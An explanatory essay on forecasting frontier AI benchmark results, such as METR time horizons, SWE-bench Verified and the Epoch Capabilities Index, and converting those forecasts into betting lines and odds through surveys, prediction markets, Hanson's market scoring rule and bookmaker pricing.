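
The most accurate method predicted a model's general capability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that capability. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method for their forecasts, with Chatbot Arena ratings as the intermediate step, because nearly every frontier model had a public rating there. The ranking of methods is uncertain, since few models were at the frontier and some of the test periods lasted only two months. But even the best method had a typical error of 8 points over these short periods, which is a useful minimum for the uncertainty around a betting line set this way.

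Among all 38 models, compute was the better direct predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release dates. Dates did better at the frontier, where a release date also reflects improvements in algorithms and training methods that a compute figure leaves out.

### The SWE-bench Verified forecasts for 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best scores on SWE-bench Verified for the beginning of 2026. They made one forecast for weak elicitation, which uses a simple harness and little effort to improve the model's performance, and one for strong elicitation, which uses the best publicly known systems. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public system known to use it.

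The paper gives two figures for each forecast, 54% or 55% with weak elicitation and 87% or 85% with strong elicitation. The best year-end score in Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey was 80.9%, so the strong-elicitation forecast was 4 to 6 points too high. The survey's median forecast of 88% was also too high. The 87% forecast implied a gain of about 25 points from the starting score of 62.2%, and the actual gain was about 19.

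Only the strong forecast is comparable with that result, and only roughly, because the companies and teams behind the top scores used different harnesses. Using the *AI-2027* review's figure of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make the miss slightly smaller. Comparing 80.9% with the weak forecast would wrongly suggest that scores had risen 26 points more than expected. Testing the weak forecast fairly would require running a late-2025 model in the original harness, which gave models two command-line tools and a file editor and stopped them after 50 messages or 2 million tokens.

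Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that reason at length before answering. The strong forecast was instead too high. One possible reason is that they assumed a perfect model could score 100%, when faulty problems may have made the highest possible score lower.

They also expected strong systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That interval spans nearly two years, so the central forecast of 87% was less precise than it looked.

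### Why outsiders fall back on release dates

OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts but withheld the model's size and training compute. Even less information is public about more recent models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no public compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems in the sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, too few to fit a reliable curve for predicting time horizon from compute. Costa chose the systems rather than counting every release, but the sample includes many of the models people bet on.

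Knowing a model's training compute would not always have helped to forecast its score. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each full GPT generation before GPT-5 used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and other post-training of a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques could match a model's performance using a tenth of the compute to train the base model.

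A forecaster who relied on the old pattern would have expected far too large a jump. A forecaster with an accurate leak about GPT-5's compute might have set the line below GPT-4.5's score, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. By contrast, a forecast that started from o3's time horizon and applied METR's 196-day doubling time to the period between the o3 and GPT-5 releases would have matched GPT-5's first measured horizon.

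Training compute is also hard to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model counts towards the smaller one's total. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

### What to do with a rumour about model size

Suppose a forecaster has set a line of 70% based on release dates and then hears that the new model is ten times the size of the last one. She first needs to know what "size" means. A base model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with ten times the parameters therefore uses ten times the compute if it trains on the same amount of text, but no more than before if it trains on a tenth as much. In models that use only some of their parameters for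 each token, compute depends more on the number used than on the total.

Next, she should check how much of the increase her line already includes. A trend through earlier models reflects the usual growth in compute, so only unusually large growth is a reason to raise the line. The type of benchmark also matters, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a bigger base model should help more directly on tests of knowledge than in mathematics, where later training makes a larger difference.

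GPT-4.5 shows that even a correct rumour about a model's training compute may be of little use to a forecaster. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, assuming that GPT-4.5's base model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 was at or above the trend. But Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Someone who had bet on GPT-4.5 to lead in coding because of its size would probably have lost.

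If the forecaster gives the rumour a 50% chance and thinks the extra compute would add 4 points to the score, she should raise her expected score by 2 points. Her line should move by about the same amount, to 72%. That change is small compared with the typical error of 8 points for the best method in Pimpale and colleagues' test. A leaked score from a smaller model trained by the same recipe would justify a larger change, because it would also reflect the quality of the recipe.

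## Turning a central estimate into odds

The forecaster who heard a rumour about model size moved her line to 72%. To give odds on a score above 80%, she also has to judge how far the result might fall from her line. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, about the typical error of the best method in Pimpale and colleagues' test. A score of 80% is one standard deviation above her line, so the chance of a higher score is about 16%, and fair odds against that are a little over 5 to 1.

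### Choosing the scale

The same bell curve doesn't work for a line of 90%. Its 95% range runs from 74% to 106%, and it gives an 11% probability to scores above 100%. Cutting the curve off at 100% removes the impossible scores but lowers the median to about 89%, so it no longer matches the forecaster's line.

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, are a better scale for percentages, and the ECI formula also uses them. At 90%, a model solves nine problems for each one it fails. Suppose an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides that 9:1 ratio by 1.5. The score then falls to 86% (6:1) or rises to 93% (13.5:1). Two standard deviations give 80% and 95%. On this scale, scores always stay between 0% and 100%, and here they spread further below 90% than above it.

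The factor of 1.5 should come from past forecast errors. In the 2025 survey on SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast implied a ratio of 7.3 and the actual ratio was 4.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.7. The choice of factor matters most for the odds of extreme scores. With a line of 90%, the chance of a score above 95% is about 3% with a factor of 1.5 and 8% with a factor of 1.7.

Time horizons need a logarithmic scale because they grow by multiplication. Wildeford's 90% interval for GPT-5 ran from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, which is 1.5 hours either side of his median of 2.9 hours. On a logarithmic scale that interval is lopsided, because the bottom is about half the median but the top is only about 1.5 times the median. If he had a bell curve in hours in mind, the chance of a horizon above 6 hours was about 1 in 3,000, which seems far too low when one unusually good model could double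 the record.

The ECI needs no conversion because equal steps in points already correspond to roughly equal ratios in task length, so a bell curve in plain points is a reasonable choice.

### Where the spread comes from

On the logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of 0.1 means a typical error of about 10%, and 0.69 means a factor of two. A forecast for a named model has four main sources of error: the trend, the release date, the model's deviation from the trend, and the measurement.

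Uncertainty about the trend matters more in longer forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that the frontier time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5, the two ends of that interval imply growth by a factor of 1.6 or 1.4. Over two years, they imply a factor of 21 or 8.

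That interval assumes a single steady trend, but the forecaster may be unsure which trend applies. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. If the old pace would have doubled a time horizon in six months, the new pace could multiply it by 2.8 to 7 in the same period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but results from the unreleased models rule that out. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's results are compatible with several growth curves. An outsider therefore has reason to give some weight to more than one trend.

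The release date matters little when the model is nearly out. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week delay raises the expected horizon by 8%, and a three-month delay raises it by 68%.

Models also deviate from the trend, sometimes by a lot. The 131-day trend gave 7.9 hours for early February 2026, while METR's corrected results were 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two misses suggest a standard deviation of about 0.37 in natural-log units, part of which comes from measurement error.

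### Errors that two models share

METR originally reported 95% intervals of 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are about 0.32 and 0.36. Adding both to a forecast that starts from o3 counts much of the same error twice.

The reason is that both models attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ widely in difficulty for AI, so an easy sample of tasks raises every model's estimate. A few tasks can have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet got a time horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. If METR had happened to include some easier tasks in that range, Sonnet's horizon would have been longer, and similar models' horizons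 probably would have been too.

If the tasks happened to suit o3, the forecaster's baseline already includes that advantage, and GPT-5 will probably share it. She only needs to add the error that the models don't share. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.32, the standard deviation of the error in their ratio is 0.45 when the two errors are independent and 0.20 when their correlation is 0.8.

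The 0.8 is an assumption. Kwa and colleagues call the errors highly correlated, but in a later note METR says only that error bars are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models, so 0.20 may be too low. But repeating a test on the same tasks can give very similar results. METR measured horizons of 116 and 119 minutes for o3 when it ran its revised tasks with two different sets of testing software.

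Anyone using o3's horizon on METR's old tasks to predict GPT-5's horizon on the new ones would have needed a much wider distribution, because shared errors from the choice of tasks would no longer cancel out.

METR's intervals leave out some errors that affect every model. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25 to 40%. This correction matters for judging what the model can do, but it affects a bet on METR's published figure only if METR changes its method.

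Shared errors also change the odds on combined bets. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of beating their lines. If the results are independent, the chance that both beat their lines is 25%. If the errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, that chance rises to 37%. A bookmaker who multiplied the two chances would then lose money.

For GPT-5, the four sources might add up as follows. The figures are illustrative, and the one for the model's own deviation is a round number based partly on the February 2026 results, which nobody had at the time.

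| Source of error | Standard deviation (logarithmic) |
|---|---|
| Trend: doubling every 4 months or every 196 days | 0.12 |
| Release date: about a week either way | 0.05 |
| GPT-5's own deviation from the trend | 0.35 |
| Measurement error not shared with o3 | 0.20 |
| All four together | 0.42 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Removing the errors from both the trend and the release date would only reduce it from 0.42 to 0.40.

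### Fair odds on GPT-5

Greenblatt's median for GPT-5 was 2.75 hours, slightly below the fast trend from o3. He called a horizon of more than 6 hours plausible but unlikely, without giving a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that he meant 10%.

Together with the median, that number fixes a lognormal curve. On a bell curve, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so

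standard deviation = ln(6 / 2.75) / 1.28 = 0.61

For any other threshold, the forecaster divides ln(threshold / 2.75) by 0.61 and looks up the quotient in a table of the normal distribution. A threshold of 3 hours gives 0.14, which corresponds to a 44% chance of a higher score. If a bet has probability p of winning, the fair profit on a win is the stake multiplied by (1 − p)/p.

| Threshold | Chance of over | Fair profit on $10 bet on over | Fair profit on $10 bet on under |
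|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 70.0% | $4.30 | $23.30 |
| 3 hours | 44.3% | $12.60 | $8.00 |
| 6 hours | 10.0% | $90.00 | $1.10 |

METR's first result, 2 hours 17 minutes, was at about the 38th percentile of this curve. Of the three over bets, only the one on over 2 hours would have won.

The curve is slightly wider than Cotra's January range for the end of 2026, which has a standard deviation of about 0.58, even though her forecast looked eleven months ahead and GPT-5 was due within weeks. It is also much wider than a curve based on the four sources of error alone, which would have a standard deviation of 0.42 and give only a 3% chance of more than 6 hours. A forecaster who mistakenly added o3's measurement error twice, as if the models had taken unrelated tests, would get 0.58 and a 9% chance, close to Greenblatt's assumed 10%. A better reason for going above 3% is that GPT-5 might have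 been an unusual kind of release.

### Three scenarios instead of one

GPT-5 might have been the large jump Greenblatt had allowed for, or it might have been no better than o3. A mixture gives each scenario its own curve and probability. The numbers below are again assumptions.

- **Ordinary update (75%):** median 2.75 hours, standard deviation 0.42.
- **New-generation jump (15%):** median 6 hours, standard deviation 0.5.
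- **Disappointing release (10%):** median 1.5 hours, about the same as o3, standard deviation 0.3.

To find the chance of passing a threshold, the forecaster multiplies the chance in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. For 6 hours, the chance is 3.2% for an ordinary update, 50% for a jump and practically zero for a disappointment:

0.75 × 3.2% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.10 × 0% = 9.9%

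The table compares the mixture with an ordinary update alone and with the single wide curve from the previous example.

| | Ordinary update only | Single wide curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 49 min |
| Under 1.5 hours | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Over 3 hours | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Over 6 hours | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Over 12 hours | 0.02% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Adding the two unusual scenarios to the ordinary update moves the line by only four minutes, because one raises it and the other lowers it. But the fair odds against a score above 12 hours are over 4,000 to 1 for an ordinary update alone and about 80 to 1 for the mixture. Someone who offers 500 to 1 because the line looks right could lose a lot of money.

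The single wide curve also gives a 10% chance of more than 6 hours, but it does so by widening the whole forecast, which leaves 43% of the probability between 2 and 4 hours, compared with 49% for the mixture. The mixture is better if the forecaster expects most releases to be routine and a few to be very different.

It is also easier to update. Suppose OpenAI's launch results make a jump look impossible but don't change the relative odds of the other two scenarios. The forecaster drops the jump scenario and scales the other two probabilities up to 88% and 12%. Her median falls to about 2 hours 35 minutes, and the chance of more than 6 hours falls from 10% to 3%.

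A forecast that mixes two scenarios can have a gap in the middle. On ARC-AGI-3, all of GPT-6 Astra's scores were below 63% with the Standard harness and above 96% with the Provider Adapter. If a question doesn't name the harness and each is equally likely to be the one that counts, any line between 63% and 96% gives even odds. The midpoint, about 80%, is therefore a fair line even though the score is unlikely to be near it.

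METR's intervals can be lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its abilities. The interval for Opus 4.6, about 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation on that scale of roughly 0.4 below the estimate and 0.9 above it. For a model near the limit of the tests, a forecaster can use a different width on each side of the median, which leaves the betting line at the median and lengthens only the upper tail.

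### The chance that there is a score

All these odds assume that the model comes out and somebody tests it. If a missing result counts as No, the chance of Yes has three parts:

P(Yes) = P(release in time) × P(measurement, given release) × P(over, given both)

METR's results page offers a rough guide to the chance that a released model gets a result. By September 2026, it had time horizons for five of the eight models from that year that it mentioned. That is 63%, but the page leaves out some models without a result, and METR had added nothing since May, so a forecaster might reasonably use 55%. With an 80% chance of release in time and the 44% chance of a horizon above 3 hours, the probability of Yes is about 19%. Most of the remaining 81% is the chance that there will be no result.

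Each probability has to be conditional on the events before it. A later release gives the developer more time to improve the model. With a four-month doubling time, a one-month delay raises a median of 2.75 hours to 3.27 hours and the chance of a score above 3 hours from 44% to 56%. But a delay can also mean that training has gone badly, in which case the forecaster should raise her median by less or even lower it.

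The score can also affect whether METR publishes it, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using until November. Suppose the line is 24 hours and a model has a 40% chance of a true horizon above it. Suppose also that METR publishes a figure half the time when the horizon is above the line and three quarters of the time when it is below. Out of 100 such cases, METR would publish 20 results for models above the line and 45 for models below it. Even if every published figure were accurate, only 31% would be above the line. If the question resolves N/A when no result is published, the probability of "over" should therefore be set at 31%, not 40%.

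The longer tasks METR added in November should weaken this effect but probably haven't removed it, since Kinniment and colleagues still say AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Signs of a bad distribution

The chance of passing a threshold cannot rise as the threshold gets higher. A forecaster who judges each threshold separately can easily break this rule. Suppose she offers bets at 44% for over 3 hours and 47% for over 4 hours. Someone can pay her 44 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the result is over 3 hours, and 53 cents for one that pays $1 if it is 4 hours or less. At least one contract must pay out, so the buyer spends 97 cents and gets back $1, or $2 if the result is between 3 and 4 hours.

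It is also a bad sign if a forecast gives a named model no chance of scoring below an existing one. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 86 minutes, below the earlier o3's 94, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122, below the earlier GPT-5's 138. The best score by any model has almost no chance of declining, because a weaker release doesn't lower the record. It would fall only if the tester revised an earlier score.

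The range should also be wide enough to include the forecaster's past misses. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an unusually large miss in forecasting the time horizon of models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, two to six times their figure for 2028. The estimate is rough because few tasks on their test were still hard enough for Astra, but even 8 minutes, the bottom of their wider range, would have passed the 2028 figure more than a year early.

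## How surveys, prediction markets and bookmakers set the line

A forecaster can check her own odds against lines from surveys, people trading with each other, people trading against a formula, or a bookmaker. The same people with the same beliefs could produce a different line under each method.

### Survey medians

In a survey, each person predicts a score, and the organiser uses the median, or middle answer, as the line. If five people answer 62%, 66%, 70%, 73% and 95%, the median is 70% and the mean is 73.2%. The median would stay at 70% even if the last person had said 99%. This protects the line from extreme answers, but it also gives someone who has seen the actual result no more weight than someone who is guessing.

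The forecasting site Metaculus collects many such answers. On 17 August 2026, the 143 forecasters on its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* predicted that the best scores before September would be 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 87.4% on OSWorld Verified, a test of operating a computer. Metaculus had annulled the part of the question about FrontierMath Tier 4. Three weeks earlier, forecasters on the site had predicted a best ARC-AGI-2 score of 96.5% before 2027. The expected share of failed puzzles was thus 9% by September and 3.5% four months later, though different people answered the two questions.

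A survey can also ask for probabilities. In the informal poll of METR's staff, posted under Manifold's ladder for 2026, respondents gave an average chance of 68% that the best time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 22 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second.

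### Order books

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model scores over 70%. On an exchange with an order book, people post the prices at which they will buy or sell it. The highest bid might be 52 cents for 100 contracts and the lowest offer 56 cents for 100, with another 200 for sale at 60. The 4-cent gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the bid-ask spread, and websites often show the midpoint, 54 cents, as a probability of 54%.

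Someone who wants 200 contracts buys 100 at 56 cents and 100 at 60, for $116. The cheapest contract for sale now costs 60 cents, so the midpoint rises to 56 cents even if nobody has learned anything about the model.

If a contract on a score over 70% trades at 54 cents, the median is above 70%, but one price isn't enough to tell how far above. If a second contract, on a score over 75%, trades at 38 cents, the price falls 16 cents over those 5 points. Assuming it falls evenly, it reaches 50 cents at about 71%, which is the line.

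### Hanson's market maker

An order book produces a price only when people who disagree come to trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed a formula that always provides a price at which people can trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts from a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. Hanson's rule pays a constant plus b × ln(probability), so she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes.

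In the market version, anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. She is paid for the new number and pays for the old one, so her profit is

profit = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happens. The sponsor of the market chooses b, which sets the stakes. In this example b is $100 and the sponsor starts the "over" at 50%.

| | If over | If under |
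|---|---|---|
| First trader moves it from 50% to 70% | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Second trader moves it from 70% to 60% | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Sponsor | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

If the first trader believes the chance is 70%, she expects to make $8.23, and stopping at any other price would earn her less. In practice she buys contracts that pay $1 each, and the price rises as she buys:

price of an outcome = e^(q/b) / sum of e^(q/b) over all outcomes

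Here q is the number of contracts sold on each outcome. She buys about 85 contracts on "over" for $51.08, an average of 60 cents each, which raises the price to 70 cents.

The sponsor's result depends only on the first and last prices, however many trades come between them. If the market starts at 50%, she can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or $69. With six equally likely score ranges, the limit is $179. Hanson points out that the sponsor minimises her expected cost by starting the market at her own estimate. The method works as an ordinary scoring rule when few people trade and as a market maker when many do, according to *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003).

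A larger b also makes it harder for one person to move the price. To move it from 50% to 70%, a trader has to risk $511 when b is $1,000, compared with $51 when b is $100. Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula, and its traders can also leave standing orders.

### Bookmakers' quotes

A bookmaker sets the line and odds, and takes the bets himself. Suppose he sets the line at a score of 70% and asks bettors on either side to risk $11 to win $10. A bettor needs to win 11 times out of 21, or 52.4% of the time, to break even. The break-even probabilities for the two sides add up to 104.8%, and the 4.8 points above 100 are his margin. If people bet $1,100 on each side, he takes in $2,200, pays the winners $2,100 and keeps $100 whatever the score.

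Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that bookmakers take large positions on the outcome rather than moving the line until the money on both sides is equal. His data covered prices and the amounts bet over a season of American professional football. The bookmakers predicted games better than their customers did and set prices that exploited the customers' biases.

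A bookmaker can expect to earn more by leaving the bets unbalanced when bettors are too optimistic. In the example, suppose fans of the new model bet $1,650 on the over and only $550 on the under. The bookmaker loses $950 if the score is over and makes $1,150 if it is under. If both outcomes are equally likely, he still expects to make $100. But if the fans are too optimistic and the over has only a 45% chance, he expects to make $205. Raising the line until the bets balanced would guarantee him $100, which is $105 less than he expects to make by leaving the line alone.

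Levitt's *How Do Markets Function?* (2003), the earlier version of the study, adds that the risk was minimal across all games combined and that few if any bettors could consistently beat the bookmakers. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* reports similar behaviour among illegal operations, all of which took on substantial financial risk even though cheap ways to hedge were available.

A bookmaker may therefore set his line above his own median when the public is too excited about a model, and a forecaster who copies the line copies some of the public's overestimate. Levitt's results may not apply well to AI benchmarks. Football games are mostly independent of each other, while a surprise in AI progress can move many scores in the same direction. A bookmaker also may not know more than his customers, some of whom build the models.

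### When a price is not a probability

Fees and spreads push quoted prices up. On 16 December 2025, in its market *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, Robinhood offered contracts on OpenAI at 72 cents, Anthropic at 26 and Google at 6. Only one company can have the best model, barring a tie, yet the three prices add up to $1.04 before the broker's fees. Dividing each by 1.04 gives 69%, 25% and 6%. This correction is reasonable if the markup is about the same proportion of each price.

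Thin trading is a bigger problem for forecasts of a single model. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page based on Polymarket data, covers a market on whether the next Claude Opus model would debut with at least 35% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On 28 July 2026 the price was 97 cents and the volume was $19.98, so one person could have set that price with about $20.

Markets on the best score by any model aren't necessarily busier. On 26 April 2026, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1580 Coding Arena Score* showed a price of 60 cents and a spread of 64 cents. If 60 was the midpoint, a buyer had to pay 92 cents and a seller got 28. The page also showed a 4-point rise over the past day, although nobody had traded in that time. By 12 June, a similar market with a threshold of 1560 had attracted 29 traders and $1,151, according to Struct's *Will any AI model reach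 1560 Coding Arena Score*.

A contract's price also depends on how long it ties up money. The Opus contract was due to pay out by 31 December, 156 days after the 97-cent price. At 5% annual interest, a dollar paid on that date was worth 97.9 cents in July. If the stake earned no interest, a price of 97 cents would correspond to a probability of about 99%. For a contract at 60 cents, the same correction adds about one percentage point.

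Because betting is risky, people stop trading before the price matches their belief. Under the Kelly rule, a common formula for sizing bets, a trader with $1,000 who thinks a 60-cent contract has a 65% chance of paying out would stake 12.5% of her money, or $125. That may be too little to move the price to 65 cents. An investor with a lot of money in Anthropic might pay more than the fair price for a contract on OpenAI, as insurance.

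With play money, a few rich accounts can affect prices more than fees or interest do. By 1 February 2026, people had traded about Ṁ9,000 (mana, Manifold's play currency) on Manifold's whole ladder of thresholds for 2026. One trader had posted a single order for Ṁ10,000 at 59%. The price of that threshold could not fall below 59% until others filled an order like that or the trader withdrew it.

Combining prices from different sites does not help if their questions differ. Prediction Hunt shows an average price for Anthropic to have the best coding model at the end of 2026. That average combines a Kalshi contract on who leads a coding leaderboard on 31 December with a Polymarket contract on which company first reaches a score of 1550 on a different leaderboard. The average is therefore not the probability of either event.

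### How a question's author shapes the answer

Manifold's market on the best time horizon of any model released by August 2026 had six ranges. The prices below, in percent, come from four dated copies of the market. The medians assume that probability is spread evenly within each range.

| Range | 13 Sep 2025 | 14 Oct 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 7 Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 18 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
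| 6 to 8 hours | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |
| 8 to 12 hours | 22 | 27 | 27 | 32 |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17 | 17 | 16 | 36 |
| 16 to 24 hours | 19 | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| 24 hours or more | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 11.5 h | 10.3 h | 9.2 h | 12.7 h |

The line fell by more than two hours in the autumn of 2025. By 7 February 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had risen by three and a half hours. METR hadn't yet measured that model, but it had published its revised tasks, on which most of the recent models had longer time horizons than on the old ones.

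The ranges may have influenced the early prices. A trader with no opinion might give each of the six ranges the same probability. The median would then be 12 hours, because three ranges are below 12 and three are above. In September, when only 13 people had traded, the prices were fairly even and the median was 11.5 hours. Whoever set the ranges may have centred them on a sensible forecast. But Manifold's February 2026 market had cut-offs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 hours. The same trader would have put the line there at 6 hours, even though the two deadlines are only six months apart.

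Those February ranges are also uneven on a logarithmic scale. The range from 8 to 16 hours is a doubling, which makes it 2.4 times as wide as the range from 6 to 8. Cut-offs in equal ratios, such as 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 and 16 hours, would avoid this. Another Manifold market divides the doubling time itself into half-month ranges, but these cover unequal amounts of growth. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 16 if the doubling time is 3 months and 11 if it is 3.5 months, but by about 3 if it is either 7 or 7.5 months.

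The August market's creator also told traders which doubling time each cut-off implied, starting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours, so they could compare the cut-offs with their own trend forecasts. Reaching 8 hours required a doubling every 7 months, 12 hours every 5.3 months, and 16 hours every 4.5 months. When a trader asked what a five-month doubling time would give, the answer was about 13.5 hours.

But the list went out of date when METR revised its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours. From that figure, the horizon had to double only every 7.3 months to reach 12 hours, and even METR's slow trend since 2019 gave 14 hours. A copy of the Manifold page from 7 February, when the line was 12.7 hours, still showed the old list, so traders who relied on it would have bet too low.

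All four copies predate the market's close on 31 October. The highest horizon METR had published by then was "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If that version counts as a released model, the result rules out the four lower ranges but doesn't show which of the top two is correct. Traders had given those two ranges 21% in February. METR published results on its longer tasks in November, too late to count for the question.

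### Two lines for the end of 2026

A copy of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, stored on 25 March 2026, shows these prices.

| Highest ECI in 2026 | Price | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155 to 160 | 4% | 5.8% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% | 16.8% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% | 37.8% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 66.8% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 85.8% |
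| 180 to 185 | 7% | 92.8% |
| 185 or more | 7% | 99.8% |

The median is the score at which the running total reaches 49.9, half of 99.8. The total is 37.8 at a score of 170, which leaves 12.1. The range from 170 to 175 holds 29, so the median is 42% of the way through it, at 172. The same steps give 174 for the Manifold copy from 19 April.

The best score in mid-December 2025 was 154, according to the rules of another Manifold market. If it kept rising by the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, it would be about 168.5 at the end of 2026. Traders in the March copy therefore expected it to rise by about 17.5 points a year, and those in April by more than 19.

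GPT-6 Astra scored 167 at first and 166 in Lee's later data. Adding four months of progress at the usual pace gives 171 or 172 for the end of December, so the March line still looks good and the April line looks a little high. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models now lead the index. The market will use the scores Epoch AI shows on 31 December, so a refit like the one that changed Astra's score by a point could move a leading score near 170 into a different range.

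When a market and a simple trend disagree, it isn't obvious which to trust. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues, but argues that these percentages understate the markets' advantage. In the sports data, adding teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4. For the ECI, a forecaster with no other information in March could reasonably have set her line between the trend and the market, at about 170.

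Traders betting on a ladder of thresholds for the best time horizon of 2026 had the line at about 20.4 hours on 1 February. Growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to that line implies a doubling time of 208 days, or nearly seven months.

That is slower than the traders' own estimates. In the Manifold thread, one trader put the recent doubling time at 4.5 to 5 months and another used five. A five-month doubling time would give 33 hours, yet traders put the chance of "over 32 hours" at only 23%. Part of the gap may be due to the possibility that METR would publish no comparable number. Cotra had also started from the slow trend, but raised her median somewhat because recent progress might be faster.

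The ladder's probabilities of 71% for over 16 hours and 23% for over 32 are close to the 68% and 29% from the poll of METR's staff. The traders could read that poll in the comments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 moved the February line

Manifold's market on the best time horizon of any model released by February 2026 shows how quickly a line can become obsolete and how the date on a stored copy can mislead. A copy from 8 March lists 91 traders and Ṁ89,000 of trading, but one stored on 25 March lists 67 traders and Ṁ49,000. Those totals don't normally fall, so the 25 March copy must contain older prices. It also lacks the comments that traders wrote on 7 February, so its prices are from before then.

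| Range | Before 7 February | 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 25% | 0.2% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 57% | 0.1% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 13% | 92% |
| 16 hours or more | 4% | 7% |

The median of the earlier prices is 6.8 hours, almost the same as the 6.9 hours that METR's slowest trend gave for Opus 4.6. In July 2025, a Manifold trader called 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet to make based on current trends".

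By 8 March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 and corrected its estimate, the line had risen by about three quarters, to about 12 hours. The 12 hours comes mainly from METR's figure, because the market put 92% on the range of 8 to 16 hours, and you can't tell from that price where in the range the median is. Anyone who bought that range at 13% could have sold at seven times the price.

After METR published its first measurement of 14.5 hours, "16 hours or more" was still priced at 25%. One trader complained about the price, saying that this outcome could win only if METR revised its methods in a way that sharply raised the result, or if another model did better. Another trader replied that Grok 4.20 might do better. By 8 March, after METR had corrected its measurement downwards, the price had fallen to 7%.

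### Kalshi's coding contract

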